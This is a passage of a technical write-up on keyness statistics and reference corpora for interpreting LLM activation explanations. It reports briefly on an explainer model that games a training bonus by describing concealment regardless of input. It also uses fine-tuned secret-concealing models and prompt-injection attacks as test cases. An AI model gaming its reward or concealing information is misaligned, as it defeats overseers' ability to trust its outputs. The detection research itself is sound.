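Nearly all the wrong answers were empty or generic words like "secret", "password" or "yes", rather than wrong candidates. Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to surface form competition, a term from Holtzman and colleagues. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so any probability given to a generic answer leaves less for the specific one.

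Suppose an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 60%, "password" 20%, the correct word "moon" 10%, and the other nineteen candidates 10% between them. Twenty sampled answers will include "secret" about twelve times and "moon" about twice. Forced choice excludes "secret" and "password", so "moon" rises to 50% and each of the other candidates gets less than 3%. Lift has a similar effect. If all twenty models follow this pattern, each with its own word, "secret" has a lift of 1 and "moon" has a lift of 10.

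A specific word can therefore be rare in the samples even though the oracle has picked it up from the activation. Drawing more samples helps, but not always enough. In 44 to 64% of cases, depending on the oracle, none of twenty sampled answers named the secret word. Forced choice still found it in about a quarter of these cases, where guessing would succeed one time in twenty. But forced choice needs a list of candidates, which nobody has for an ordinary activation.

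"Secret" and "password" also come from different sources. "Secret" is in the oracle's question, while "password" is in some of the prompts given to the secret-word model. The oracle isn't given those prompts, so it probably got "password" from the activations, in which case it correctly picked up part of the prompt rather than the secret word. Varying the activation shows that "secret" is a background word, but showing this for "password" requires a comparison with other models given the same prompt.

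NLA explanations may have a related problem because they are short. Blasi Núñez and colleagues noticed that explanations tended to contain few words about concealment at token positions where they often named the secret word, and vice versa. They suggest that one dominant concept can crowd out another. When they trained the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with a bonus for naming the secret word, the rate at which it did so rose by 26 percentage points on average, and the rate for concealment words fell by 9. For Gemma 3 12B both rates rose, so crowding out isn't inevitable. When it does happen, a word can become rarer in the explanations only because another word took its place.

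### Genre labels and the limits of stop-word lists

Background words can mislead a language model that reads explanations as easily as they mislead a person who counts them. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this kind of reading on three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and extreme sports. A language-model agent read explanations of how each version's activations differed from the original model's and had to work out what the fine-tuning had taught. On a scale from 1 to 5, its conclusions averaged 2.67 when it used NLA explanations, 3.18 when it used an activation oracle, and 1.80 when it had no access to activations but could ask the models up to five questions.

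To find out why the NLA did worse than the oracle, the researchers read its explanations. Nearly all of them had a genre label, usually at the start, such as "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". Only some mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning, and then only in passing. The agent mistook the labels for the main finding, and its conclusions rarely mentioned the harmful behaviour. This diagnosis fits the pattern, although rerunning the agent without the labels would test it more directly. It doesn't fit all three models equally well, because the NLA beat the oracle on bad medical advice, 2.80 to 2.00.

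The usual way to remove uninformative words is a stop-word list. A standard list would delete "with" from the financial label but leave "blog-style", "tone" and "structure", the words that caused the problem.

Adding scaffold words to the list by hand works for fixed phrases. Kobak and colleagues used more than 100 search patterns to delete copyright notices and similar strings from 286,744 abstracts, and a researcher could similarly delete "Final token" from the start of a paragraph safely. Single words are harder. "Secret" is a default answer for an oracle that has to name a secret word, but in an NLA explanation it may be the first sign that a model is hiding something. "Book" is common for every secret-word model, but deleting it would hide the right answer for one of them. Kobak and colleagues sorted 900 excess words into content and style by hand, and left a few unlabelled because their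 use was ambiguous.

A stop-word list also treats each word as either informative or not, but how informative a word is depends on how its rate changes. If "structure" appears in 30% of explanations in general and in 70% for a model fine-tuned to write outlines, the word is one of the best clues to the fine-tuning. A stop-word list that includes "structure" would delete it from both sets.

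## Building the reference corpus

Researchers studying explanations can choose from roughly five kinds of reference corpus. In the table, a reference "removes" a word if the word is about as frequent there as in the target corpus, which brings its lift close to 1.

| Reference | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| General English text | Common words such as "the" | The explainer's format and favourite words, and everything from the input |
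| The explainer with no activation, a random vector or the mean activation | Phrases the explainer writes by default | Habits that only real activations trigger, such as genre labels |
| Explanations of unrelated activations | Words common to most explanations | Words about the topic, the genre or the prompt |
| Explanations of matched activations | Everything the two sides share | The property of interest, and anything else that happens to differ |
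| Explanations written from the text alone | Whatever a reader could infer from the text | Information found only in the activation, and mistakes in reading it |

References further down the table usually have more in common with the target and so remove more. That can include the finding itself.

### Genre and size

Corpus linguists usually use a general corpus as their reference. According to *Querying keywords*, Mike Scott, who developed the keyword program WordSmith, often found three types of keyword: names, words that indicate what a text is about, and frequent words such as "because" or "already", which may reflect its style. With such a reference, style words would dominate the keyword list for NLA explanations, because "structured", "tone" and "format" are far more common in explanations, whatever activation they describe, than in newspapers and novels.

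Geluso and Hirch (2019) studied this effect of genre in *The reference corpus matters*. They made keyword lists for the research of staff in two applied linguistics programmes, comparing each programme's work with three reference corpora of different registers, the last of which was published research in applied linguistics. A term that the whole field uses should hardly stand out against that last corpus. For explanations, the equivalent of genre includes the explainer, its prompt, the kind of text and the token position. The reference should match the target in all of these except the one the researcher is studying.

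The choice of reference corpus deserves at least as much attention as the scoring formula. *The influence of the benchmark corpus on keyword analysis* (2023) notes that switching between similar statistics has little effect on the keywords. *Problematising characteristicness* lists the attributes of the comparison corpus among the subjective decisions that critics want researchers to acknowledge.

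The reference corpus usually needs to be larger than the specialised one, as Scott (2003) advised a student in *Re: size of reference corpus* whose reference was only half as big. In 100 independent explanations, a word with a background rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of not appearing at all, which would make its lift infinite. In 2,000 explanations, it should appear about ten times. Torrielli and colleagues report that the open NLAs produce about 130 tokens per explanation, so 2,000 explanations would take about 260,000 tokens. It is better to explain 2,000 different activations once each than 20 activations 100 times each, because the background rate is an average over activations.

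Two corpora of equal size can also serve as references for each other. This gives two keyword lists of similar length, which is useful for comparing two models.

### Explanations of nothing in particular

A researcher can leave the placeholder in the prompt unfilled to easily see what the explainer writes in response to the prompt alone. But the explainer was not trained on unfilled prompts, so it may produce text that it never produces when the placeholder is filled.

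A random vector at least fills the slot. Its length doesn't matter for an activation oracle, whose formula rescales any vector it receives, but for an NLA it should be about as long as a real activation. The corpus needs more than one random vector, because the explainer may describe each one differently.

The mean activation is closer to real data because it contains what all of a model's activations have in common. However, explanations of the mean don't show how often a word appears in explanations of individual activations. In the earlier example, half the activations came from chats, and "structured" had a background rate of 43.5%. The mean of those activations is a single vector, and the explainer might open every explanation of it with "Structured" or none at all. The estimate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and more samples would make it more precise but no more accurate.

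All of these help find fixed phrases, but estimating the background rate as the lift formula defines it requires explanations of many real activations. Those activations can come from unrelated texts, such as ordinary deployment transcripts. The mix of texts determines the rate, as we saw with "structured".

### Matched activations

A matched reference differs from the sample only in the property of interest. Both can come from the same transcript. Torrielli and colleagues studied prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in the data a model has to process. The injected instruction and the genuine data around it were in the same user message, so both had the same role in the conversation. A language model judged whether each explanation was about the threat. Across the four open models, such explanations were 13 to 66 times as common inside the injected instruction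 as outside it.

The sample and reference can also be matched by using two models that read the same text. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also subtracted the original model's activation before asking for an explanation. A reference corpus is still necessary after subtraction, which only cancels what the two activations share and doesn't remove the explainer's habits from its description of the remainder. Differences between activations are also probably unlike anything in the explainer's training data, because they lack the component common to all of a model's activations. A reference for them should therefore consist of explanations of other differences.

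### Over-matching

If the reference also contains the signal, the comparison subtracts it. Suppose an explanation contains a word with probability s when the signal is present and b when it is absent, and that the signal is present in a share c of the reference. Then

lift = s / [ (1 − c) · b + c · s ]

With s = 60% and b = 1%, a clean reference gives a lift of 60. The lift drops to 8.7 if a tenth of the reference carries the signal, and to 2.0 if half of it does. If a fraction c of the reference carries the signal, the lift can't exceed 1/c, however strong the signal is.

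Torrielli and colleagues had this problem with Tensor Trust, a collection of attacks in which people try to hijack a model told to protect an access code. On all four models, explanations were about the threat less often inside the attack than outside it. The instruction to protect the code was enough to make an explanation count as being about the threat, even without an attack. Between 68 and 86% of all positions in these transcripts counted, so the text outside the attacks was useless as a reference.

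Secret-word models have the same problem with words about concealment. For Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, such words appeared in the explanations of all twenty secret-word models. If a researcher compared these models with each other, "hint" would have a lift near 1, even though they are all hiding something. Blasi Núñez and colleagues point out that they have no control for their concealment vocabulary. Models fine-tuned on something unrelated to secrets would be a suitable control.

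Over-matching is hard to notice because a word lost this way doesn't appear on the list. *Problematising characteristicness* mentions a related criticism of keyword analysis, that it concentrates on differences and neglects similarities. Using a loose and a strict reference side by side helps. If "hint" had a lift of 30 against ordinary fine-tuned models and 1 against other secret-word models, it would probably reflect something common to all secret-word models.

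### Counting each secret word in every model's explanations

For the secret words, the other secret-word models are close to an ideal reference. Blasi Núñez and colleagues had twenty versions of each of four base models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B). The versions of a base model differed mainly in their secret word. All twenty had learned the same game and received the same twenty neutral prompts, none of which asked for a secret word. One prompt contained a secret word, "dance", but every version received it.

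For each base model, counting every secret word in every model's explanations gives a table with 20 rows, one per secret-word model, and 20 columns, one per word. The 20 cells on the diagonal contain the rates for the right word, and the other 380 contain false positives. A small version with invented numbers shows how to read it:

| Model's secret | "book" | "moon" | "flag" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "book" | 70% | 1% | 1% |
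| "moon" | 40% | 30% | 1% |
| "flag" | 40% | 1% | 2% |

Reading down the columns compares the same word across models, which cancels the explainer's preference for particular words. "Moon" then stands out clearly for its own model, with a lift of 30. "Book" has a lift of 1.75, and "flag" is too rare to say much about. Reading along the rows instead would make it look as if all three models are hiding "book".

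In the real tables, most false positives were rare, except for "book", which had an any-of-4 rate of 40% for Qwen2.5-7B, and, to a lesser extent, "song".

For most of the words, the control makes the raw hit rates more convincing. If other models' explanations hardly ever mention "moon", the explainer's habits can't account for nearly all the mentions for the "moon" model. But the lift for "book" would have been only 2.5 even if the word had appeared for every difference from the "book" model. "Book" ranks near the top of a list sorted by hit rate, although it is one of the results that the evidence supports least.

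The average over all twenty models changes much less. If the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had learned nothing about the "book" model, a background rate of 40% would have added only 2 percentage points to the average hit rate. So the general conclusion that NLAs recover most of the secret words still holds.

Subtracting 40 points from the published hit rates for "book" would be a mistake, however, because those rates are separate for each token position, whereas the control pools all positions. The explainer may well write "book" more often at some positions than at others, so a proper correction would need the background rate at each one. Related words can also distort the comparison. For Gemma 3 12B, "blue" appeared in about 6% of the explanations of the "flag" model, perhaps because many flags are blue. Counting this as background for "blue" slightly understates how well the explainer did.

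Labels of sparse autoencoder features show a similar pattern. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested twelve small models, each trained to have a quirk about either Italian food or military submarines. It scored each model by the share of relevant features that changed with training, and set the noise floor at the 95th percentile of the scores that noise produced. Only one model scored above its floor, a submarine model with 0.062 against a floor of 0.057. The best food model scored 0.070, but its floor was 0.075. Without separate floors, the food model would wrongly have ranked above the submarine model. These results come from one set of features and models with a billion parameters, so they don't show that feature labels fail in general.

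### The same control after further training

Blasi Núñez and colleagues used the cross-model count again when they trained the NLAs with a bonus for naming the secret word. An explainer could earn some of that bonus by mentioning more concrete nouns, without getting better at reading activations.

Six of the twenty secret-word models were used for training, seven for selecting settings, and seven for the final test. On the test models, the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B mentioned a model's own secret word in 9.2% of explanations before training and 35.8% afterwards. Mentions of the other models' words stayed mostly below 2%, though they should also have risen if training had only made the NLA use more nouns.

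Before training, the NLA mentioned "leaf" in about 5% of the explanations for every test model. After training, this stopped, but "snow" began to appear, reaching 12.6% of explanations for one model with a different secret word. Training did not help with every model, as "flag" and "flame" remained rare even in explanations for the models with those secret words. For Gemma 3 12B, the improvement was much smaller, from 5.9% to 10.0%, with false positives of 1% or less. The check covers only secret words, so it would miss a new tendency to write another word, such as "river".

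With half the bonus, concealment words appeared in nearly 100% of explanations at almost all positions after one pass through the training data. Blasi Núñez and colleagues interpret this to mean that the NLA describes the guessing game whatever the input. Without a reference for comparison, the keyword count would have looked like an almost perfect result.

The researchers also tried to build the control into the reward by deducting 0.5 whenever an explanation named a wrong secret word from the training set. Recovery of the right word rose faster at first, to about 45% within 100 steps, but then fell to roughly the level reached without the penalty. Concealment words became more common late in training, possibly because describing the game was safer than guessing a word.

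### Networks with random weights

All of these references use the same model but change the activation or the training. A more radical test is to run the whole analysis on an untrained network. If the results look just as good, they can't be evidence of anything the model learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, both trained and with several kinds of random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation of when the feature is active. It then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a set of texts were marked correctly.

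In many settings, explanations for random networks scored about as well as those for trained ones. But features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, while those in trained networks became less token-specific in later layers. A feature active only on the word "harbour" is easy to explain accurately, and it requires no learning beyond telling tokens apart.

Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, and scores fell to about chance. Noise was thus a much weaker baseline than a random network given real text, which is a reason not to use random vectors as the only reference for explanations.

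Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders found something in a trained model, not that they found nothing. Earlier work had found clearer differences between trained and random networks, both in one-layer models and in networks trained on chess. Heap and colleagues also found larger gaps in their smaller models, and suggest that concepts in board games may not be sparse in the way words are.

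Work from 2026 has found further cases on both sides:

- In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers fixed important parts of the autoencoder at random values instead of randomizing the model. One version lost only 6% of explained variance compared with its fully trained counterpart.
- *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) again found high explanation scores for a random GPT-2, but the features did not recur when the researchers trained the autoencoder again from a different random start. Repeating the training can therefore expose what the score misses.
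- *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used a method that reads a model's raw dimensions without an autoencoder, and it did separate the two kinds of network. For Qwen 3.5-4B, the score was 0.80 with trained weights and 0.61 with random ones. None of the 175 features tested reached the threshold of 0.75 in the random version.

Whether a random network is hard to outperform therefore depends on the method and the measure, and the only way to find out for a new method or measure is to run the random-network control.

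*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) makes the general case for such controls. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis did not correct for the large number of regions tested, so it found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

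Their remedy is to repeat the analysis on B randomized systems and count how many do at least as well as the real one:

p = (1 + number of randomized systems that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

They applied this test to probes. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random versions of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. In a third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. Much of that information was already in the word embeddings, but by the final layers, probes on the trained model clearly outperformed probes on versions in which everything after the embeddings was random.

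This test measures what training has added, because random layers can pass on what the input already contains. Failing it therefore doesn't mean that the information is absent. For other questions, a researcher can randomize only some layers, rotate the activations at random, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained model. Méloux and colleagues ask that people report which control they chose.

They also respond to the objection that better methods will solve these problems, arguing that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical controls. They reply to those who judge explanations by their usefulness that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce spurious findings if it has no control. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. A keyword list could qualify, as long as nobody presents it as a finding.

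For secret words, the other models can serve as the randomized systems. If the "moon" model's explanations mention "moon" more often than any of the other nineteen models' explanations do, p is 1/20, or 0.05, and sampling more explanations can't lower it.

A network with random weights is harder to use with an NLA, because each NLA works only on models similar to the one it was trained on. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B still worked on lightly fine-tuned versions but was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens. A random network is likely to differ even more, so explanations of its activations would be a poor estimate of the background rate. The equivalent of Heap and colleagues' method would be to train a new NLA on the random network. That NLA's explanations might well look sensible, because the warm-up would teach it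 to summarize text, and even random layers preserve much of the text.

### Explanations from the text alone

An explanation can also be accurate and specific but add nothing to the input text. If an activation comes from a passage about the moon, "moon" will pass every comparison with unrelated activations, but the researcher could have learned that by reading the passage.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this. They define privileged information as what a person can learn from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. They examined two explainers that answer questions about activations: Patchscopes, which needs no training, and LIT, a trained forerunner of activation oracles. The questions were factual, such as what currency a country uses. As a baseline, they gave the same language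 model the original text and the question, without any activation.

| Average accuracy | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Access to the activations did not help on average, although LIT beat the text-only baseline on both sports tasks with Llama. Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and answered the questions from the reconstruction. This worked about as well as LIT for most tasks, so an explainer could succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

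To separate information in the explainer from information in the model under study, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of invented people, each with a nationality, a favourite food and other attributes. When the attributes fitted the stereotypes suggested by the names, LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. When the attributes were shuffled, accuracy fell to 3%, and the explainers scored higher against the original answers, apparently because their output was based on the names. With made-up names and attributes, accuracy was zero throughout.

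Conversely, an explainer trained on the made-up people gave correct answers about them even when given activations from a model that had not been trained on them. In a keyword count, words from these answers would look specific and accurate but reveal nothing about the model under study. Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

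Li and colleagues limited their main tests to question answering and models with about 8 billion parameters. They still consider explainers promising and call for better-controlled tests, such as ones using inputs that the explainer and the model under study would respond to differently.

Secret-word models come close to this. Karvonen and colleagues chose evaluation tasks that require information absent from the input text. Torrielli and colleagues gave three copies of a model, with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow", the same text, which contained none of these words. Text reconstruction can't explain three different answers from one text, so NLAs can convey more than the text, at least for a word planted by fine-tuning. This doesn't show that they do so in any particular explanation of an ordinary model. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues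 (2026) still describe text reconstruction as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate, and they have released a set of tests called AObench.

For a keyword count, the corresponding reference is a set of explanations written from the text alone. NLA researchers already have something like it, because Claude wrote the warm-up summaries from text without seeing any activations. A researcher could collect such summaries for the texts in the target corpus, with each text cut off at the same token. It would be better still to have a copy of the model under study write them in the explainer's format, because otherwise the keyword list will include words that only reflect differences between the two writers.

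Words can stand out against this reference without being privileged information, because the explainer has to work from an activation and gets details wrong, while the writer of the summaries sees the exact text. For example, "Sillok" would probably have a high lift here too, although the passage on Korean history never mentions that source.

The reference can also remove words that correctly describe the activation. A summary of the unfinished couplet might well predict "rabbit", since it rhymes with "grab it" and the first line mentions a carrot. "Rabbit" would then have a low lift, even though editing the activation changed the rhyme, which is good evidence that the model was planning to use it.

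## Scoring each word against the reference corpus

Each word has one count in the target corpus and another in the reference corpus, and a keyness measure combines the two into a single score for ranking. Linguists have proposed dozens of these measures, and the same word can rank at the top under one and near the bottom under another. Three invented words show how this happens. Suppose the target corpus contains 20,000 words of explanations and the reference corpus contains 200,000 words.

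| Word | Occurrences in target | Occurrences in reference |
|---|---|---|
| "structured" | 160 | 1,500 |
| "reward" | 30 | 60 |
| "Oxford" | 4 | 0 |

"Structured" is a scaffold word. A researcher studying a model trained to exploit reward models might hope to find "reward". "Oxford" could be a real detail or a confabulation, and the only evidence is four occurrences.

### Log-likelihood

Most measures start from a table that divides all the text by word and by corpus:

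| | Target | Reference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word | a | b | a + b |
| All other words | c | d | c + d |
| Sum | N₁ | N₂ | N |

For "reward", a = 30, b = 60, c = 19,970 and d = 199,940. If the word were equally common in both corpora, its occurrences would split roughly in proportion to corpus size. The expected counts are therefore

E₁ = N₁ · (a + b) / N

E₂ = N₂ · (a + b) / N

or 8.2 and 81.8 for "reward". The log-likelihood statistic G² measures how far the actual counts are from the expected ones:

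G² = 2 · [ a · ln(a / E₁) + b · ln(b / E₂) ]

When a count is zero, its term in the formula is zero. The full formula has two more terms, for c and d, but they barely change the score of a word that makes up a small share of the text. "Reward" scores 2 · (38.98 − 18.61) = 40.7, "Oxford" 19.2 and "structured" 0.6.

G² compares the assumption that each corpus has its own rate for the word with the assumption that both have the same rate. It is twice the logarithm of how many times more probable the counts are under the first assumption. If all words were independent draws, G² would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time for a word with equal rates. "Reward" and "Oxford" pass that threshold easily and "structured" doesn't. A word that is unusually rare in the target corpus also gets a high G², so the researcher has to check separately whether the word is more or less common there.

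*Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* (Dunning, 1993) recommended likelihood-ratio tests because the usual alternatives assumed normal distributions. That assumption fails for rare events, which make up a large part of real text. *Comparing Corpora using Frequency Profiling* (Rayson and Garside, 2000) applied the test to whole corpora, and it became the standard in keyword analysis. *Evaluation of keyness metrics* (Sönning, 2023) reviewed 47 articles with keyword analyses and found that about 80% relied on this test.

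### Why almost every word becomes significant

G² grows with the amount of text, even when word rates stay the same. "Structured" makes up 0.80% of the target corpus and 0.75% of the reference corpus, and it scores 0.6. At the same rates, it would pass 3.84 if both corpora were seven times as large, and it would score 59 if they were 100 times as large.

Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, argues that significance tests are a poor way to find interesting words. People choose words for a purpose, so no two collections of text have exactly the same underlying rates, and a large enough sample will reveal the difference. Linguists want to know whether a difference has a reason worth knowing about, but a test only indicates whether there is enough data to detect it.

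To demonstrate this, Kilgarriff took 820 long texts from the British National Corpus and randomly assigned half to each of two corpora, so any difference between the two was arbitrary. For each word he computed its contribution to a chi-squared test, an older test related to G². If he had assigned individual words at random instead of whole texts, the contributions would have averaged 0.5. They averaged 18.76 for the ten most frequent words, falling to 1.15 for the rarest group. The average exceeded 3.94, a contribution significant at the 99.5% level, in every frequency group among the 10,240 most common words.

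The same problem affected Hofland and Johansson's comparison of British and American English, in which they marked words with significantly different frequencies. Kilgarriff observes that virtually all common words were marked. Most of the rarer marked words were recognizably British or American, but a common word marked as British might well be marked as American if the comparison were repeated with new texts.

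Kilgarriff's random halves differ so much because words cluster within texts, and a better estimate of sampling error can correct for that. A separate problem is that even a perfect test will detect the difference between 0.80% and 0.75% once the sample is large enough. Samples of explanations can reach that size quickly, because generating another 10,000 takes only computing time.

Koplenig (2019) argues that corpus linguists should abandon significance tests because a collection of naturally occurring language doesn't meet the assumptions needed to draw conclusions about a whole language. This objection applies less to explanations, since an explainer samples at random and a researcher can choose activations at random from a defined set of transcripts. The tests then have a clear meaning, though a high G² doesn't necessarily indicate a large difference.

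### Log ratio and other effect sizes

*Keyness* (Gabrielatos and Marchi, 2011) compares how linguists define keywords with how they score them. The definitions refer to a difference in frequency, while G² measures the evidence that a difference exists. The paper's survey found that almost all studies examine only the top of the list, so the choice of measure determines which words researchers look at.

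Gabrielatos and Marchi proposed an effect size, which measures how large the difference is. Their %DIFF is the difference between the two rates as a percentage of the reference rate, which is 6.7% for "structured" and 400% for "reward". A more common choice is log ratio, which Andrew Hardie introduced in CASS's *Log Ratio*, a post by a corpus research centre at Lancaster University:

log ratio = log₂ [ (a / N₁) / (b / N₂) ]

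This is the PMI again, but with words rather than explanations as the unit. A word's score rises by one point each time the ratio of its frequency in the target corpus to its frequency in the reference corpus doubles. "Structured" scores 0.09, while "reward" scores 2.32 because it is five times as frequent in the target corpus as in the reference corpus. More text makes these estimates more precise but doesn't systematically raise them.

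Log ratio also identifies words whose frequency is about the same in both corpora, which Hardie calls lockwords. If both corpora consist of explanations, the frequent words with a log ratio near zero are a good first draft of a list of scaffold words.

"Oxford" has no log ratio, because the formula would divide by zero. Hardie works around this by replacing the zero with 0.5, which gives "Oxford" a ratio of 80 and a log ratio of 6.3. This puts it far above "reward", but the score depends heavily on the replacement value. It would be 5.3 with 1 and 8.6 with 0.1.

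Even without zeros, ratios favour rare words, which need only a few lucky occurrences to score highly. Kilgarriff's own suggestion, in *Simple maths for keywords*, is to add a constant k to both rates before dividing:

score = (f₁ + k) / (f₂ + k)

Here f₁ and f₂ are frequencies per million words. With k = 1, "Oxford" scores 201 and "reward" scores 5.0, but with k = 100, they score 3 and 4. The researcher uses k to set how rare a word can be and still rank highly, but the data don't determine the right value.

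Another remedy is a minimum frequency. *ThaiTrees* (2026), which compares Thai vocabulary across domains, ranks words by the odds ratio, which is closely related to the rate ratio. It requires at least 10,000 occurrences in both the target and the reference, and more than ten target documents. With a minimum that high, chance has little effect on the ranking, but a low minimum mostly changes which rare words rank highest. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) cite a published list of baby names that best signal educated parents. A name had to occur at least ten times to qualify, and they suspect that the top names barely exceeded that minimum. A minimum in the reference corpus has another drawback for explanations, because it excludes every word that the explainer uses only for the target.

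### Tf-idf

Search engines often weight words by tf-idf, or term frequency times inverse document frequency. In the common version that Monroe and colleagues describe, it is

tf-idf = f · ln(1 / df)

where f is the word's share of the text in one document or group, and df is its document frequency across all documents or groups. The formula rewards words that are frequent in one document and absent from most others.

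If the target corpus and the reference corpus are the only two documents, "structured" and "reward" appear in both, so each has df = 1. Both score zero because ln 1 = 0, even though "reward" is five times as frequent in the target. "Oxford" appears in only one document and has the only positive score, 0.0002 · ln 2 = 0.00014.

Adding more documents helps only partly. Suppose the explanations from twenty secret-word models are pooled into one document per model. If "moon" occurs just once in every other model's explanations, it scores zero even for the "moon" model, because df counts how many documents contain a word, regardless of how often it occurs in each. More sampling makes such stray mentions more likely. Tf-idf works better when each explanation is its own document, for example when finding the explanations that best match a search for "reward". But the formula includes no comparison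 with a reference corpus and no measure of uncertainty.

### Log-odds with an informative prior

Monroe and colleagues compared scoring methods on US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000, to find the words that distinguished Democrats from Republicans. People who know the debate can judge the resulting word lists, because Republicans tended to talk about babies and Democrats about women and their right to choose.

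Subtracting one party's word counts from the other's made "the", "of" and "and" look Republican because Republicans spoke more. Subtracting proportions corrected for this, but common words still filled the lists, with "to" as the top Democratic word. Deleting stop words would have removed "her", which matters in the abortion debate. The odds ratio favored rare words instead. Republicans were 5.4 times as likely to use forms of "baby", which makes sense, but 7.4 times as likely to say "April". Adding a small constant to the zero counts put "Chinese" and "bankruptcy" among the most partisan words. "Bankruptcy" came from an amendment to stop protesters at abortion clinics from using bankruptcy to avoid fines, which wasn't central to the debate.

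According to Monroe and colleagues, both failures occur because the ranking ignores how much each word's score varies by chance. Differences in proportions vary most for common words, and log ratios vary most for rare words, so the noisiest words rank highest. Their solution has four steps.

The first is to estimate each word's probability in each corpus with some help from prior knowledge. The observed share y / n, the word's count divided by the corpus size, is unreliable for rare words. They therefore add α imaginary occurrences of the word, out of α₀ imaginary words in total:

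estimated probability = (y + α) / (n + α₀)

These pseudo-counts form a Dirichlet prior, the standard way to express expectations about a set of probabilities that add up to 1. An uninformative prior gives every word the same α, while an informative one makes α proportional to how common the word is in general, so "the" gets many more pseudo-counts than "nuclear".

The second step converts the probabilities to odds, p / (1 − p), and subtracts the logarithms:

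δ = ln [ (a + α) / (N₁ + α₀ − a − α) ] − ln [ (b + α) / (N₂ + α₀ − b − α) ]

For uncommon words, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so without the prior δ would be nearly the log ratio with a different base. The third step approximates the variance of δ, which is large if either count is small:

σ² ≈ 1 / (a + α) + 1 / (b + α)

Finally, dividing by the standard deviation gives a z-score:

z = δ / σ

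The example uses a prior of 1,000 pseudo-words, divided among words in proportion to their frequency in the two corpora combined. For "reward", α = 1,000 · 90 / 220,000 = 0.41, δ = 1.57 and σ² = 1 / 30.41 + 1 / 60.41 = 0.049. The standard deviation is 0.22, so z = 7.1. The z-scores for "structured" and "Oxford" are 0.8 and 1.0.

For the Senate speeches, z-scores with a weak prior brought out the contrast between the baby and the woman but left "the", "of" and "not" on the lists. Monroe and colleagues then used an informative prior based on Senate speech about all topics, equivalent to 500 words per party per day. On the Republican list, this replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" with "alive", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessary".

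*X-Blocks* (2026) applies this method to natural-language explanations for automated vehicles to find which words are associated with each driving situation. It compares the explanations for each situation with those for all the others and takes the prior from the full set of explanations. The same design would suit the secret-word models.

### Why the measures disagree about "Oxford"

| Word | G² | Log ratio | z-score |
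|---|---|---|---|
| "structured" | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.8 |
| "reward" | 40.7 | 2.32 | 7.1 |
| "Oxford" | 19.2 | 6.3 | 1.0 |

All three measures give "structured" a low score. "Oxford" ranks first by log ratio and second by G², but its z-score is barely above that of "structured".

Log ratio doesn't account for how little data there is. G² does, but it is only approximate for such small counts. The target corpus makes up 1/11 of all the text, so if "Oxford" were equally common in both corpora, four independent occurrences would all fall in the target with probability (1/11)⁴, or 1 in 14,641. The usual conversion of G² to a probability gives about 1 in 84,000, which overstates the evidence almost sixfold. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events* (Moore, 2004) compares it with G² on associations between words in two languages.

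The exact calculation still points to a real difference, so the z-score of 1.0 looks too low because of the variance formula. "Oxford" has a pseudo-count of only 0.018 and never occurs in the reference corpus, so the second term of the variance is 1 / 0.018 = 55. The approximation assumes that the actual counts are much larger than the pseudo-counts, but here the reference count is zero. If the reference corpus contained "Oxford" once, the z-score would rise to 3.3, although the evidence for a difference would be weaker. G² would correctly fall from 19.2 to 14.4.

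A different prior changes the scores as follows:

| Pseudo-words in the prior | "structured" | "reward" | "Oxford" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

For "structured" and "reward", a larger prior makes the two corpora look more alike, which lowers the score. Monroe and colleagues saw the same effect in the Senate data. Their prior had almost no effect on topics with a lot of speech and strong partisan differences, but it overwhelmed the estimates for topics with very little speech. For "Oxford", a larger prior at first raises the score, because it reduces the inflated variance faster than it reduces δ. Above roughly 100,000 pseudo-words, the reduction in δ outweighs the reduction in variance, and the score falls.

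A researcher who ranks words by z-score should therefore state the size of the prior and check whether the top words still rank highest when the prior is ten times larger or smaller. In this example, "reward" stays first in every case. Words that never occur in the reference corpus need a separate check, preferably with an exact test.

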